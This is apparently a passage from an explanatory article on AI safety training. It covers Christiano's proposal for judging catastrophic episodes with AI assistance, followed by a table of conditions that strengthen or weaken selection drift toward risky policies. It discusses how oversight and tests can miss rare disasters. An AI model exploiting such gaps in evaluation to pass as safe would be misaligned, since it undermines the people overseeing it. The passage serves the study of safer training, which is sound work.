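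The judge must also distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. If someone runs into a stationary robot, a judge who looks only at the collision will call the episode catastrophic. No policy could then be safe in every environment, and training would never finish. Christiano therefore asks the judge to mark an episode as catastrophic only if the policy made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. A capable system might also do harm that looks innocent to a person, so he suggests that people judge such systems with help from AI.

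### Conditions that strengthen or weaken drift

In the table, "derived" means the effect follows from the arithmetic of simplified examples, "measured" means an experiment found it in trained agents, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but untested.

| Condition | Effect on drift | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More episodes per candidate | Weakens it once risky candidates usually have several disasters, though a slightly longer test can briefly make it worse | Derived |
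| More candidates | Strengthens it if the added candidates are riskier and earn more in ordinary episodes | Derived |
| Larger premium | Strengthens it; with no premium there is only missed exposure, and a negative premium favors safer policies | Derived |
| Truncated losses | Strengthens it, and can make even unlimited data favor the risky policy | Derived |
| More frequent disasters in training | Weakens it | Measured in one simulated robot; the effect of weighting is derived |
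| Poor memory of past disasters | Lets avoided dangers return, which gives selection more risky candidates | The return of dangers is measured in simple games; the effect on selection is derived |
| Known range of loss | Weakens it if the range is known to differ between candidates; has no effect if all have the same range | Derived |
| Ranking by CVaR | Has no effect while one disaster is enough to reject a risky policy; weakens drift in longer tests | Derived |
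| Extreme-value training | Weakens it if smaller losses lead up to the disaster | Conjectured; the measured benefit is smaller hedging losses on extreme paths |
| Inspecting internal activity | Weakens it if the estimate can reveal a danger that the record lacks | Conjectured |
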